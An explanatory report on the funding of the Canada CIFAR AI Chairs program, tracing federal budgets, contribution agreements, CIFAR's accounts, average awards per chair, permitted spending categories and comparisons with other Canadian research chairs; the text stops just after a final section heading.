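# How the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program Is Funded and What Each Chair Receives

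## How a chair is set up and who pays for it

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program gives artificial intelligence researchers at Canadian universities research money for five years at a time. The federal government funds the program, and CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit in Toronto) runs it. The program began in 2017, when Canada launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy. "Chair" means both the position and the person who holds it.

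Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, reported $24 million for 42 new and renewed chairs in the large funding round of May 2026. That averages about $571,000 per chair for the full five years, or roughly $114,000 a year (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). These averages are calculated from the total, not published award amounts, and some of the 42 may receive much more than others. CIFAR promises "long-term, dedicated research funding" on its program page but gives no amount there.

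Other programs of this kind do have a stated amount. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs, a separate federal program, come with $10 million over seven years, and CIFAR's Global Scholars, who are early in their careers, get $100,000 each. Both figures appear in ISED (2022), an evaluation by the federal department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development of its own funding to CIFAR.

### Who does what

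ISED oversees the strategy and funds it through contribution agreements, which are federal contracts that pay an organisation for stated purposes and require it to report on its spending. CIFAR holds the agreement that covers the chairs. It approves each appointment, pays out the money and brings the chairs together at an annual meeting.

The three national AI institutes are Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. They nominate the chairs, and every chair belongs to one of them. The institute can be in a different province from the chair's university. In the May 2026 list, Yuhong Guo of Carleton University in Ottawa and Sandra Zilles of the University of Regina are both Amii chairs, while Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia (UBC) is with Vector.

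The institutes also receive federal money unrelated to the chairs. According to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), they got $60 million in the strategy's second phase (2021 to 2031) to help businesses develop and use AI, under their own agreements with ISED. A headline about federal funding for Mila or Vector may therefore be about money other than chair funding.

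Each chair works as a professor at a host university. One permitted use of the award is a "salary supplement", which implies that the chair's ordinary salary comes from elsewhere, presumably the university.

### From the federal budget to the researcher

The 2021 federal budget set aside $162.2 million for CIFAR's part of the strategy. ISED commits this money to CIFAR through a ten-year contribution agreement. CIFAR generally books it as revenue in the year of the matching expense, which may be much later than 2021. Some of the 2017 money lasted until the 2024–25 fiscal year, according to CIFAR's *Financial Statements* (2025). For several years, a chair's money could therefore have come from either the 2017 or the 2021 funding.

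At least in the first phase, the money went next to the institutes. ISED found that 93% of the strategy's money had gone directly to the three institutes, while CIFAR kept 7% for administration, coordination and a program on AI and society. The 93% paid for more than chairs, but ISED intended 69% of the first-phase money for the chairs program, far more than CIFAR's 7% could cover. Two other details support this. The funding agreements between CIFAR and the institutes contain the rules on what chairs may buy, and ISED's evaluators looked at one institute's expenditures to see how chairs had spent their awards.

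There is less evidence for the second phase. Chair money probably still goes to the institutes, but that is an inference. CIFAR's accounts for the year to March 2025 list $20.7 million for the chairs program and $6.0 million for "Institution Support", but not who received either amount. The separate lines could mean that the institutes no longer receive chair money, but they could equally well sort the spending by purpose, with the institutes receiving both. ISED's second-phase evaluation has no counterpart to the 93% figure.

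How the money gets from the institute to the researcher is undocumented in both phases. Neither federal evaluation confirms that the university holds the account, though it probably does, since it employs the professor and enrols the graduate students whom the award supports. Institutes do send money to universities. The University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026) describes a $30 million investment by Amii in the university, with CIFAR's support, that paid for the appointment of 25 researchers. That was a hiring campaign, though, and the chair awards may be paid separately. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, wrote that the chairs "help AI institutes and schools pay for faculty and their labs", which is consistent with either arrangement.

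The money goes from ISED to CIFAR and then to an institute, though the good evidence for that second step is from the program's first phase. The money probably also passes through the university's accounts, but this is unproven.

### Appointment, renewal and the five-year term

A researcher becomes a chair when an institute nominates them and CIFAR approves the nomination. The steps between nomination and approval are less clear. For the strategy, CIFAR has a national program committee, which includes several chairs, and an international scientific advisory council, but ISED mentions no role for either body in its description of the selection process.

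The program aims to bring researchers to Canada and to keep those already there. Of the 105 chairs active in March 2021, CIFAR counted 55 as recruits and 50 as researchers the program was meant to keep. The new chairs of May 2026 include a programming researcher and a cognitive scientist from New York University, and a biologist from Florida International University.

When the five years are up, CIFAR can renew the chair for another term. Renewals now make up much of each announcement:

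- In October 2025 there were ten renewals and two new chairs, as Brooks (2025), in *Advancing AI research in Canada*, reported for CIFAR.
- In December 2025 there were six renewals and five new chairs, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.
- In May 2026 there were 20 renewals and 22 new chairs.

These lists cannot yield a success rate, because they leave out anyone whose renewal CIFAR turned down or who did not seek one.

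The length of the term is a large part of a chair's appeal to researchers. Doctoral students take years to train, and a professor with lasting funding can take one on without first finding another grant. Chairs told ISED's evaluators that stable five-year funding let them explore new topics and change direction quickly, for example towards AI safety.

Second-phase funding ends in 2031, so a full five-year award has to start by about 2026. For this reason, CIFAR and the institutes warned the government well before the money ran out that Canada would have no means of recruiting through the program after March 31, 2026, as the Saskatchewan news site paNOW reported. In July 2025 they asked for an extension to 2036.

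Ottawa did not agree immediately. The May 2026 round used the last of the $162.2 million, and its awards run to 2031. Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that every existing chair had funding until at least March 2027 and that an extension within the fiscal year would leave "no gap". The extension came in June 2026 with AI for All, the new national AI strategy. The government plans to increase the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200 under that strategy, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* (2026).

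### How many chairs there are

CIFAR announced the first 29 chairs in 2018. The number grew quickly for three years and slowly after that.

| Date | Chairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 43 | ISED, first-phase evaluation |
| 2019–20 | 80 | ISED, first-phase evaluation |
| 2020–21 | 105 | ISED, first-phase evaluation |
| 2021–22 | 113 | ISED, second-phase evaluation |
| 2022–23 | 121 | ISED, second-phase evaluation |
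| 2023–24 | 129 | ISED, second-phase evaluation |
| Before the March 2026 deadline | 126 | paNOW, citing CIFAR and the institutes |
| May 2026 | 143 | Davidson |

Federal fiscal years end on March 31. The target for the first of them was 46 chairs, and the program finished three short.

The drop from 129 to 126 shows that some chairs leave the program. Adding the 22 new chairs of May 2026 to the earlier 126 would give 148, but the published total is 143, so at least five chairs must have dropped out of the count. The 126 figure probably dates from before October 2025, in which case the seven new chairs of that autumn raise the number of departures to at least twelve. Adding up announcements may therefore overstate the program's cost, because some of the researchers listed may not have stayed for the full five years. The federal evaluations also do not cover what happens to the unspent part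 of an award when a chair leaves.

More appointments followed in the autumn of 2026. HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026), dated October 16, reported six new chairs, including Portelance's, and attributed the funding to AI for All. UBC's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026) followed a few days later. On November 20, McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* also reported six new chairs, including David Meger and AJung Moon, and one renewal, for the linguist Timothy O'Donnell.

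These are most likely the same six chairs, with each university publicising its own. If so, and if nobody has left since May, the total would be 149.

O'Donnell's renewal is also on the May list. This does not change the number of chairs, since a renewal does not add one, but it does affect a count of awards. The 42 entries from May and the seven from the autumn add up to 49 but cover only 48 people. McGill may have included an older renewal in its news about the new chairs. HEC Montréal's October notice mentions no renewal, which fits that reading. Or CIFAR may have moved the award from the old strategy's money to the new one's. Either way, it would be wrong to count O'Donnell's renewal as two awards without evidence of a second one.

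### What different records can show

Budgets, contribution agreements and audited accounts are the strongest evidence for totals. They show what the government promised and what CIFAR spent, which differ in any given year, but not what each chair received. The $20.7 million that CIFAR spent on chairs in 2024–25 could have been many equal awards, or a few large ones and many small ones.

Award announcements list the recipients and sometimes give a dollar total for the round. Dividing that total by the number of recipients gives the average award. Announcements without a total, such as the university notices of autumn 2026, show only that a chair exists.

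The place to find what a particular chair received is the researcher's own disclosures, such as a CV that lists grants by amount. Not every researcher publishes one, and those who do are not a random sample. Interviews are more common but usually leave out the sum. In the October 2025 announcement, for example, Liam Paull of the Université de Montréal told Brooks that the funds are "unrestricted", and Gauthier Gidel, also at the university, described hiring a postdoctoral researcher with them. These accounts help show what the money buys, though "unrestricted" seems hard to reconcile with the spending categories in the institutes' agreements with CIFAR.

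For the second-phase evaluation, 72 of 120 chairs answered ISED's questionnaire, and 42% of respondents said that their research would not have happened without CIFAR's financial support. Because respondents receive the money and have reason to want it to continue, their answers are better evidence of how chairs use and value the funding than of what would have happened without it.

University, institute and provincial records cover money that a chair's home institution or province adds. They are also the most likely place to find the missing last step in the funding route, since a university that administers a chair's award has to account for it. But the amounts in these records may overlap with federal funding. For example, CIFAR supported Amii's $30 million for the University of Alberta under the federal strategy, so adding that amount to the federal total could count some of the money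 twice.

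## Federal budgets, agreements and accounts: the total committed since 2017

The federal government committed at most $248.7 million to the chairs program in the strategy's first two phases, which run from 2017 to 2031. The actual figure is probably closer to $190 million. The maximum counts all second-phase money for academic talent as chair money, but CIFAR spends about a third of its strategy funding on other things. AI for All will add to the total, but the government announced the size of that expansion in chairs, not dollars.

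| Source of the money | Whole strategy | CIFAR's share | For chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one (2017 budget) | $125 million | $125 million | $86.5 million |
| Phase two (2021 budget) | $443.8 million | $208 million | at most $162.2 million |
| Addition to phase two (2024 Fall Economic Statement) | $174 million | none | none |
| Total | $742.8 million | $333 million | at most $248.7 million |

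### Separating chair money from strategy money

For phase one, the government awarded CIFAR $125 million in 2017 to create and run the strategy, according to *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Sandusky, 2022). ISED intended 69% of this for chairs, which is consistent with the $86.5 million (69.2% of the total) usually quoted for the chairs program.

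In phase two the government spread the money much more widely. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the department's web page on the program, lists five kinds of recipient:

| Recipient | Purpose | 2021 budget | 2024 addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | Chairs, other talent programs, CIFAR's own research | $208 million | none |
| Global Innovation Clusters | Use of AI in industry | $125 million | $150 million |
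| National AI institutes | Helping businesses develop and use AI | $60 million | $24 million |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | Computing power for AI researchers | $40 million | none |
| Standards Council of Canada | AI standards | $8.6 million | none |

The 2021 column adds up to $441.6 million, $2.2 million less than the official $443.8 million. That is also the difference between the $162.2 million the budget set aside for academic talent and the $160 million in CIFAR's contribution agreement. ISED probably kept the $2.2 million to pay for its own administration.

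In its 2022 evaluation, ISED split CIFAR's $208 million into $160 million for the AI strategy and $48 million for CIFAR's core activities. The $48 million does not fund the chairs, and the activities it supports include international research programs on subjects such as quantum materials, child development and fungi.

The $160 million also funds more than the chairs. In the year to March 2025, CIFAR spent $30.3 million on the strategy, including $20.7 million (68%) on the chairs program. The year before, it spent $27.7 million, including $17.5 million (63%) on the chairs program. The rest paid for institution support, national activities, a secretariat and the program on AI and society.

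If chairs take the same share of the whole $160 million, they will get between $101 million and $109 million from phase two. Adding the $86.5 million from phase one gives $188 million to $196 million, hence the estimate of about $190 million. The estimate is rough because it relies on only two years of spending, when CIFAR was still using up phase-one money, and chairs may take a larger or smaller share in other years.

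The $162.2 million is easily mistaken for a chairs budget because the chairs program is by far the largest of its expenses, and because Hemmadi (2023), in *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, described it as money "to attract and keep academics".

### Why the $742 million is not a chairs figure

The largest total in official use for the strategy is $742 million. It appears in ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. The figure is correct as a total for the strategy, combining $125 million from the 2017 budget, $443.8 million from the 2021 budget and $174 million from the 2024 Fall Economic Statement.

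But most of this money is for things other than chairs. The Global Innovation Clusters, five organisations that bring companies together on projects in fields such as manufacturing and farming, received $275 million of it, more than the highest estimate for the chairs.

CIFAR got none of the $174 million from 2024. The clusters received $150 million and the institutes $24 million, for their work with businesses. The institutes' $24 million is separate from the $24 million for chairs that CIFAR announced in May 2026, which comes from a different budget and pays for different things.

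The same briefing notes list an even larger figure of $3 billion since 2017 for AI research, talent and digital infrastructure. The 2025 budget included a $1.7 billion strategy for attracting talent to Canada, with $1 billion over 13 years for the federal granting councils to recruit researchers from abroad. A chair might benefit from some of these programs, but they are not part of the chairs budget.

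### How much CIFAR has spent

CIFAR has spent the money much later than the dates of the two phases suggest. Phase one was supposed to end in 2022, but by 2021 CIFAR had received $66.1 million for the strategy, a little over half of the $125 million.

| By | Phase one money used (of $125 million) | Phase two money used (of $160 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $66.1 million | none |
| March 2023 | $103.5 million | $10.4 million |
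| March 2024 | $119.3 million | $21.3 million |
| March 2025 | $125 million | $45.2 million |

The first row comes from ISED's 2022 evaluation and the last from CIFAR's accounts. Subtracting each year's revenue from the 2025 totals gives the two rows in between.

Five-year awards probably explain much of the delay. CIFAR appointed many of the early chairs in 2019–20 and 2020–21, and an award that starts in 2020–21 still requires payments in 2024–25. In its accounts, CIFAR describes the phase-one contract as a nine-year agreement, long enough to cover these later payments.

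The second phase also fell behind its original schedule. In the later evaluation, ISED reported several amendments to CIFAR's funding timelines, as well as deferrals of money from one year to the next. ISED dated that evaluation January 2025 but probably meant January 2026, because the evaluation covers the period up to March 31, 2025, and includes the number of people the institutes trained in all of 2024–25.

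At the end of March 2025, $114.8 million of the phase-two agreement remained. This money was still to come from the government in later years, since CIFAR's accounts show no unspent strategy funding at that date. CIFAR used $29.7 million of federal strategy money in 2024–25, and at that rate the remainder would last a little under four years, until early 2029. Unless new money is added, spending therefore has to fall well before the agreement ends in 2031.

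CIFAR also receives federal money for AI safety research under a separate five-year agreement worth $27 million. The money funds CIFAR's part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which the government launched in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI. CIFAR reports this funding separately from the strategy's and spent $1.6 million of it in 2024–25. A chair who wins a safety grant from this program receives it on top of the chair award.

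### The July 2025 request

A few months after those accounts closed, CIFAR and the three institutes asked the government for another $434 million. Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, obtained the proposal through an access to information request. It had four parts:

- $186 million to extend the chairs program to 2036
- $108 million to renew programs that help businesses use AI and turn research into products
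- $75 million for a fund to invest in scientists' startups, which the institutes suggested taking from an existing federal venture capital program
- $65 million for administration and operations

CIFAR still had $114.8 million unspent when it was asking for more, but that money was not necessarily available for new appointments. Much of it was presumably for chairs whose terms had several years to run, and for the institution support and other programs in the same agreement. The March 2026 recruitment deadline also left less time than it appeared to, because academics typically begin looking for a new position up to a year in advance.

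The institutes also argued that a larger chairs program would make researchers think twice about "aggressive international offers". They pointed to the very large pay packages that technology companies were offering, and to professors who had left Canadian universities for ETH Zurich, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Elon Musk's company xAI. These departures show that other employers were recruiting in Canada, but not how many of the professors would have stayed for a chair. The institutes also had an interest in making this case, because they would receive the money.

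The government left the request out of its November 2025 budget. Sofia Ouslis, a spokesperson for Solomon, told Hemmadi in January 2026 that Ottawa was considering whether to renew or extend the chairs program as part of its work on a new AI strategy. Solomon had said this work was two years ahead of the scheduled renewal.

The $186 million was only a request, so it does not belong in any total of federal commitments. It gives some idea of what CIFAR and the institutes thought the program would need. It may also be closer than the $162.2 million to the amount for the chairs alone, because the proposal had a separate amount for administration.

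### The May 2026 round

Three-quarters of the 42 chairs in the round of May 21, 2026, are with Amii:

| Institute | New chairs | Renewals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amii | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Mila | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Vector Institute | 2 | 3 | 5 |

They work at nine universities, including 24 at the University of Alberta. Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, told Hemmadi that the institute had been recruiting people from outside computer science who could apply AI in their own fields. The renewed chairs include some of the country's best-known AI researchers, such as Richard Sutton at Alberta and Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director.

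The $24 million that funded the round, which Davidson called an "investment", was the last of the $162.2 million rather than new money. Adding it to the $248.7 million, for a total of $272.7 million, would count it twice.

Earlier rounds raise the same problem. In April 2023, for example, CIFAR named eight new chairs and renewed seven others, the first renewals under phase two. The federal total already included the money for phase-two awards before CIFAR chose the recipients. Announcements show when CIFAR allocated the money and to whom, but adding their dollar amounts to the budget figures would count the same money twice. Adding annual spending would do the same, since it is that money at a later stage.

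The May round also helps explain why Elissa Strome spoke of funding until at least March 2027, even though the new awards run to 2031. Both dates can be right if the earliest existing awards run out in March 2027. For instance, a chair whose five-year term started in 2022 would need a renewal in 2027, and the program had no unallocated money left to pay for one.

### The commitment in AI for All

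The government released the new strategy two weeks later, on June 4, 2026. In ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), it promised to increase the program "from 130 to nearly 200 researchers", but gave no dollar amount beside the promise. The Prime Minister's Office mentioned "investments" in the program, and CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed the plan for nearly 200 chairs, but neither gave an amount.

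News reports gave different figures for the increase. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported roughly 70 more appointments, while University Affairs described growth from 143 chairs to nearly 200, which is at most 57 more. The figures differ because they start from different counts. Adding 70 chairs to reach 200 means starting from 130, which is probably a rounded count from before the May round, whereas 143 includes that round.

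The target is the same in both cases, so 70 and 143 can't be added to get the expected number of chairs. If the six appointments of autumn 2026 brought the total to 149, about 50 positions remain. Elsewhere in the strategy, ISED wrote that the program had funded "over 150" researchers, a number that most likely includes former chairs.

None of the dollar figures reported for AI for All is clearly for chairs. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, put the whole strategy at $2.3 billion, including $50 million for CAISI and $130 million for turning AI research into products. McLauchlan also reported the $50 million and $130 million, and gave a total of over $200 million for CAISI and the three institutes. The two amounts add up to only $180 million, so at least $20 million must be for something else. That money could be for chairs, but McLauchlan did not say.

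BriefGlance's *Canada's $2.3B 'AI for All' Strategy Aims to Close the Adoption Gap* gives a much higher figure, nearly $350 million to expand the institutes' operations, in addition to the $130 million. This might include the chairs, since every chair belongs to an institute. But it is not good enough evidence for a chairs budget, because BriefGlance is a weaker source than the government's documents and its figure is hard to reconcile with McLauchlan's total unless that total left out some of the money.

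In 2024–25, CIFAR spent $20.7 million on a program of around 130 chairs. At the same average cost per chair, a program of 200 would cost about $32 million a year, or $160 million over five years. This is a rough calculation, not a government figure, and it would be too low if the larger program had to offer bigger awards to compete with foreign employers. The total is comparable to the $186 million that CIFAR and the institutes requested.

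The best evidence for the actual amount would be a new or amended contribution agreement between ISED and CIFAR. Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on November 5 as the first federal budget since the strategy's launch, may also give a figure. Any amount for "AI talent" or "the national AI institutes" would have to be treated like the $162.2 million, because it could cover much more than chairs.

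## Announcements, disclosures and surveys: what one chair receives and what it pays for

On average, a chair in the May 2026 round receives about $571,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. Earlier chairs probably received more, roughly $135,000 to $165,000 a year. Chairs can use the money to supplement their own salaries. At one institute, they spent 40% of it this way, almost as much as they spent on graduate students.

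### The average award

These averages come from dividing federal money by the number of chairs, and the result depends on which money and which chairs:

| Money | Divided by | Calculated average per year |
|---|---|---|
| $24 million for the May 2026 round | 42 chairs, five years | $114,000 |
| $86.5 million intended for chairs in phase one | 113 chairs, five years | $153,000 |
| $17.5 million spent on chairs in 2023–24 | 129 chairs | $136,000 |
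| $20.7 million spent on chairs in 2024–25 | 126 to 129 chairs | $160,000 to $164,000 |

The May 2026 average is the most direct figure, because Davidson gave both a dollar total and the names of everyone who shares it. But it describes only that round.

The phase-one average is about $765,000 per chair for a full term, based on the 113 chairs of 2021–22, nominally the last year of phase one. Other counts are just as reasonable. The 105 chairs of March 2021 would give $824,000 each, and the 129 chairs of 2023–24 would give $671,000. Using 129 can be justified because CIFAR was still spending phase-one money in 2024–25.

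By then the program had also begun renewing early chairs. Sandusky (2024), in *CIFAR welcomes five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, reported renewals for three researchers from the first group of 2018. A renewed researcher counts as one chair but has had two awards, possibly from both phases.

Annual spending avoids this problem because it can be compared with the number of chairs in the same year, but it depends on when payments are made. Spending rose 18% between 2023–24 and 2024–25 while the number of chairs barely changed, so one year's payments are only a rough guide to the size of the awards. The spending may also include costs other than awards, although CIFAR's accounts list institution support and the secretariat separately.

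CIFAR has not explained why the May 2026 average is so much lower. The most likely reason is that CIFAR had $24 million left and chose to spread it over 42 people. The mix of recipients might also matter, since three-quarters of them are with Amii and about half are renewals.

Dividing the $162.2 million for phase two by ten years and 143 chairs gives $113,000 a year. This almost exactly matches the May 2026 average, but only because errors in the calculation happen to cancel out, so it doesn't confirm the lower figure. The $162.2 million pays for more than chairs, and using only the $101 million to $109 million that chairs are likely to get would bring the average down to between $71,000 and $76,000. That would be too low, because phase-one money covered much of the cost until 2025, the program had far fewer than 143 chairs for most of the decade, and many of the current terms end before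 2031.

### Amounts for individual chairs

Individual chairs may receive much more or less than the $571,000 average. If, hypothetically, each of the 20 chairs renewed in May 2026 received $800,000, the 22 new chairs would receive about $364,000 each, and the average would still be $571,000.

Some variation seems likely, because the round included Richard Sutton as well as people much earlier in their careers. Some chairs also have jobs or companies outside the university. In the McGill Reporter's *Four McGill researchers awarded prestigious AI chairs*, Dzmitry Bahdanau called the chair a rare opportunity for "an industrial researcher" to keep his ties with academia. Jeff Clune, whose chair CIFAR renewed in May 2026, had recently co-founded a startup that investors valued at US$4 billion, according to Hemmadi. A researcher with a company salary may need a smaller supplement than a full-time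 professor, or none.

Individual amounts would be the best test of the averages, but they are hard to find. Brooks (2025) named ten new and renewed chairs in *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem* and interviewed nine about their work, but did not give the size of any award. Universities tend to describe the money by how long it lasts. The University of Toronto (2021) wrote of "five years of dedicated funding" for four of its computer scientists, and Jason Peng, a new chair at Simon Fraser University, told SFU that the chair provides "stable long-term funding".

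A handful of CVs that list grants by amount would not establish a typical award, but even two or three from the same year would help. Identical amounts would suggest a standard award, but if the amounts differed, $571,000 might be a sum that no chair receives.

### What chairs can buy

CIFAR's funding agreements with the institutes allow chairs to spend the money on four broad categories, which ISED listed in its 2022 evaluation:

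- graduate students
- a salary supplement for the chair
- administrative costs
- minor hardware and equipment

ISED also reviewed what chairs at one unnamed institute spent between January 2019 and March 2021. They spent 42% on graduate students' salaries and training, 40% on salary supplements, and 18% on everything else.

ISED reasonably took this as confirmation that much of the funding supports graduate students, but almost as much went to the chairs themselves. The pandemic may have affected the split, because the institutes could not bring in students from abroad for part of this period. The other two institutes may also have spent their money differently.

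These records are fairly strong evidence that a chair is both research funding, as CIFAR describes it, and money that helps pay for faculty, as Hemmadi wrote. The award can raise a professor's pay, which helps universities recruit people who have other offers. The university presumably still pays the ordinary salary, but ISED did not say whether the supplement is capped or whether a university may use it to replace part of what it would have paid anyway.

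The four categories do not include teaching release, which means paying someone else to teach a professor's courses so that the professor has more time for research. A university could still give a chair fewer courses at its own expense.

Postdoctoral researchers, who have finished their doctorates, are not on the list either, but chairs do hire them. Csaba Szepesvari of the University of Alberta told Brooks that the money had allowed him to support more of them. Either the institutes interpret "graduate students" loosely, or the agreements for phase two are broader than the ones ISED examined. This could also be why Liam Paull described the funds as "unrestricted", though he may have meant only that chairs can choose their own research topics.

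Szepesvari said the award had also made his students less dependent on teaching assistantships, which gave them more time for research. His colleague Adam White used the money for a project that automatically adjusts the lighting in a vertical farm through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. White said the project needed a big team of students to build the hardware, write the software and run the tests. Rupam Mahmood, also at Alberta, gave the example of a paper in *Nature* that took four years, longer than many grants last.

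Chairs can spend the award only on "minor" hardware, but the computers for training large AI models can cost far more than a chair's whole award. Ottawa pays for these separately, so a chair's access to computing depends heavily on a Digital Research Alliance of Canada project that is meant to give AI researchers and chairs priority on new systems. In its second-phase evaluation, ISED found that the alliance had selected those systems almost two years late.

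### What $114,000 a year covers

If a chair received $114,000 a year and divided it the way chairs did at the institute ISED reviewed, about $48,000 would go to graduate students, about $46,000 to the professor, and about $20,000 to administration and equipment.

The 2024 federal budget set federal scholarships at $40,000 a year for doctoral students and $70,000 for postdoctoral researchers. At those rates, the $48,000 would support one doctoral student, with $8,000 left over. A chair who took no salary supplement and bought no equipment could support both a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher, with about $4,000 left over.

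Actual costs vary. Some students have their own scholarships or earn money by teaching, so they cost the chair much less. For a postdoctoral researcher, the employer has to pay for benefits on top of the salary.

Most chairs have larger research groups than this. ISED counted 254 graduates supervised by chairs in 2022–23 (about 2.1 per chair) and 310 in 2023–24 (about 2.4 per chair), well above its target of 160. If these students finished their degrees in the year they were counted, a typical chair must have at least four or five students at a time, because a master's degree usually takes about two years and a doctorate takes longer. An average award could not pay for all of them.

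Other grants presumably make up the difference. In ISED's first survey, 43 of 51 chairs (84%) said they also had money from the three federal granting councils, the main public funders of university research in Canada. The number of graduates therefore measures how much training chairs do, not how many students the program pays for.

### What chairs say about the money

ISED has surveyed the chairs twice. In the first survey, for the 2022 evaluation, 52 chairs responded. In the second, 72 of 120 responded (60%).

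In the second survey, ISED asked what had been most useful about the program. Flexibility to recruit researchers and students came first (85%), followed by contact with the AI institutes (79%) and with other chairs (77%). The last two results suggest that part of a chair's value does not depend on the size of the award.

About 30 respondents (42%) said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. About half said theirs would have gone ahead, but its scope, quality or timing would have suffered.

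For the 2022 evaluation, ISED had asked researchers in CIFAR's other programs a similar question, and only 24% said their research would not have happened. Chairs seem to depend more on CIFAR's money than those researchers do, which makes sense because CIFAR's other programs mainly pay to bring researchers together, while a chair pays for students.

The 42% leaves out the 48 chairs who did not respond. The share among all 120 would be 25% if none of those 48 thought their research depended on the money, and 65% if all of them did.

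Both surveys also asked whether chairs had considered similar positions elsewhere:

| Positions considered | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 42% | 40% |
| Both abroad and in Canada | 33% | 21% |
| Elsewhere in Canada | 10% | 10% |
| Only the position with CIFAR | 15% | 19% |

The share who had considered going abroad fell from 75% to 61%. With so few respondents, some of the drop could be due to chance. Also, more of the chairs in the second survey may already have been settled in Canada.

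ISED took the 61% as support for the program's role in attracting and keeping researchers, but the support is weak. A professor who considered a job abroad may not have had an offer, and one who did might have stayed for family reasons or because the university matched the salary. The survey also went only to people who were chairs at the time, so it missed those who had left Canada despite having a chair and those who had turned one down.

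The evidence lacks a comparison group, such as researchers whom an institute nominated but CIFAR did not approve. If far more of them had left the country or had much smaller research groups five years later, that would be good evidence that the chairs made a difference. The comparison would still be imperfect, because CIFAR presumably approves the stronger candidates, who might have done better anyway. ISED made no such comparison, and acknowledged that the many other federal AI programs made it difficult to isolate the strategy's effect.

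The international figures in the same evaluation are less encouraging than the survey results. Canada had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers in 2019 but only 3% in 2022, according to a ranking by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. ISED attributes the drop to other countries expanding faster. The chairs program may have prevented a steeper decline, but neither the ranking nor the survey shows whether it did.

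### How the award compares with other federal chairs

An average Canada CIFAR AI Chair is worth about as much per year as a junior Canada Research Chair and much less than one of the new Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs.

| Chair | Per year | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair (May 2026 average) | $114,000 | 5 years | $571,000 |
| Canada Research Chair, Tier 2 | $100,000 | 5 years | $500,000 |
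| Canada Research Chair, Tier 1 | $200,000 | 7 years | $1.4 million |
| Eddie Goldenberg Research Chair | $500,000 or $1 million | 8 years | $4 million or $8 million |
| Eddie Goldenberg Distinguished Research Chair | $1.5 million | 8 years | $12 million |

The Canada Research Chairs are the main federal chairs program for all fields. Tier 2 is for emerging researchers and Tier 1 for established ones, and either kind can be renewed once. The University of Waterloo's *Canada Research Chairs (CRC)* gives the amounts and states that the money goes to the university, not directly to the professor.

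The Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, the federal office that runs the Canada Research Chairs program, lets a university use the award for the professor's entire salary or for a replacement teacher. A Tier 1 chair may therefore bring a professor very little research money despite its $200,000 a year, whereas a CIFAR chair, which only supplements the salary, could leave more for students. Tier 2 chairs in their first term, however, get a $20,000 research stipend that the university may not spend on their salaries.

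The Goldenberg chairs receive far more money than the CIFAR chairs. They are part of the $1.7 billion talent strategy in the 2025 budget, and AI is among their priority areas. According to University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy*, the first 64 chairs come with $504 million over eight years, an average of about $984,000 per chair per year. That is nearly nine times the May 2026 average for a CIFAR chair. The $504 million is also about twice the most that Ottawa could have committed to the whole CIFAR chairs program in the AI strategy's first two phases.

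However, each Goldenberg chair has to cover more. The Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat allows universities to spend the award on the professor's full salary and to take up to 25% of direct research costs for overhead, such as heating and administration. The chairs can get another four years at half the annual amount, but only after an outside review of what their research has achieved in practice.

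A researcher can probably hold a Canada Research Chair and a CIFAR chair at the same time. The Secretariat forbids researchers to combine a Canada Research Chair with a Canada Excellence Research Chair or a Canada 150 Research Chair, two other federal programs, but the ban does not list CIFAR's chairs. Separate conditions may limit how much of each award can go towards the same person's salary.

Whether a researcher can hold both a Goldenberg chair and a CIFAR chair depends partly on which comes first. Goldenberg candidates have to live and work outside Canada when their university applies, so a CIFAR chair who already works at a Canadian university is not eligible. A Goldenberg chair who moves to Canada could conceivably become a CIFAR chair later. The Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat's *Canada Excellence Research Chairs and Canada 150 Research Chairs Administration Guide*,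 which the Goldenberg program also uses for some of its rules, warns of possible restrictions on holding a second federal award that can pay the chairholder's salary. The CIFAR award may well count because it includes a salary supplement, so the researcher would need to check with both programs first.

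## University, institute and provincial records: what is added in Alberta, Ontario and Quebec

A chair's university normally pays the professor's salary, and the institute may add its own research money. Alberta and Ontario mostly fund other work at the institutes, such as helping businesses use AI. The best-known addition, Amii's $30 million for the University of Alberta, appears to be federal money that came through CIFAR, so much of it probably overlaps with the chair awards.

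| Support | Example | Can it be credited to one chair? |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid to the chair | Salary from the university | Yes |
| Institute money for hiring or research | Amii's $30 million | Yes, if records show who received it |
| Provincial money for the institute | Alberta's $50 million for Amii | No |

### What the university pays

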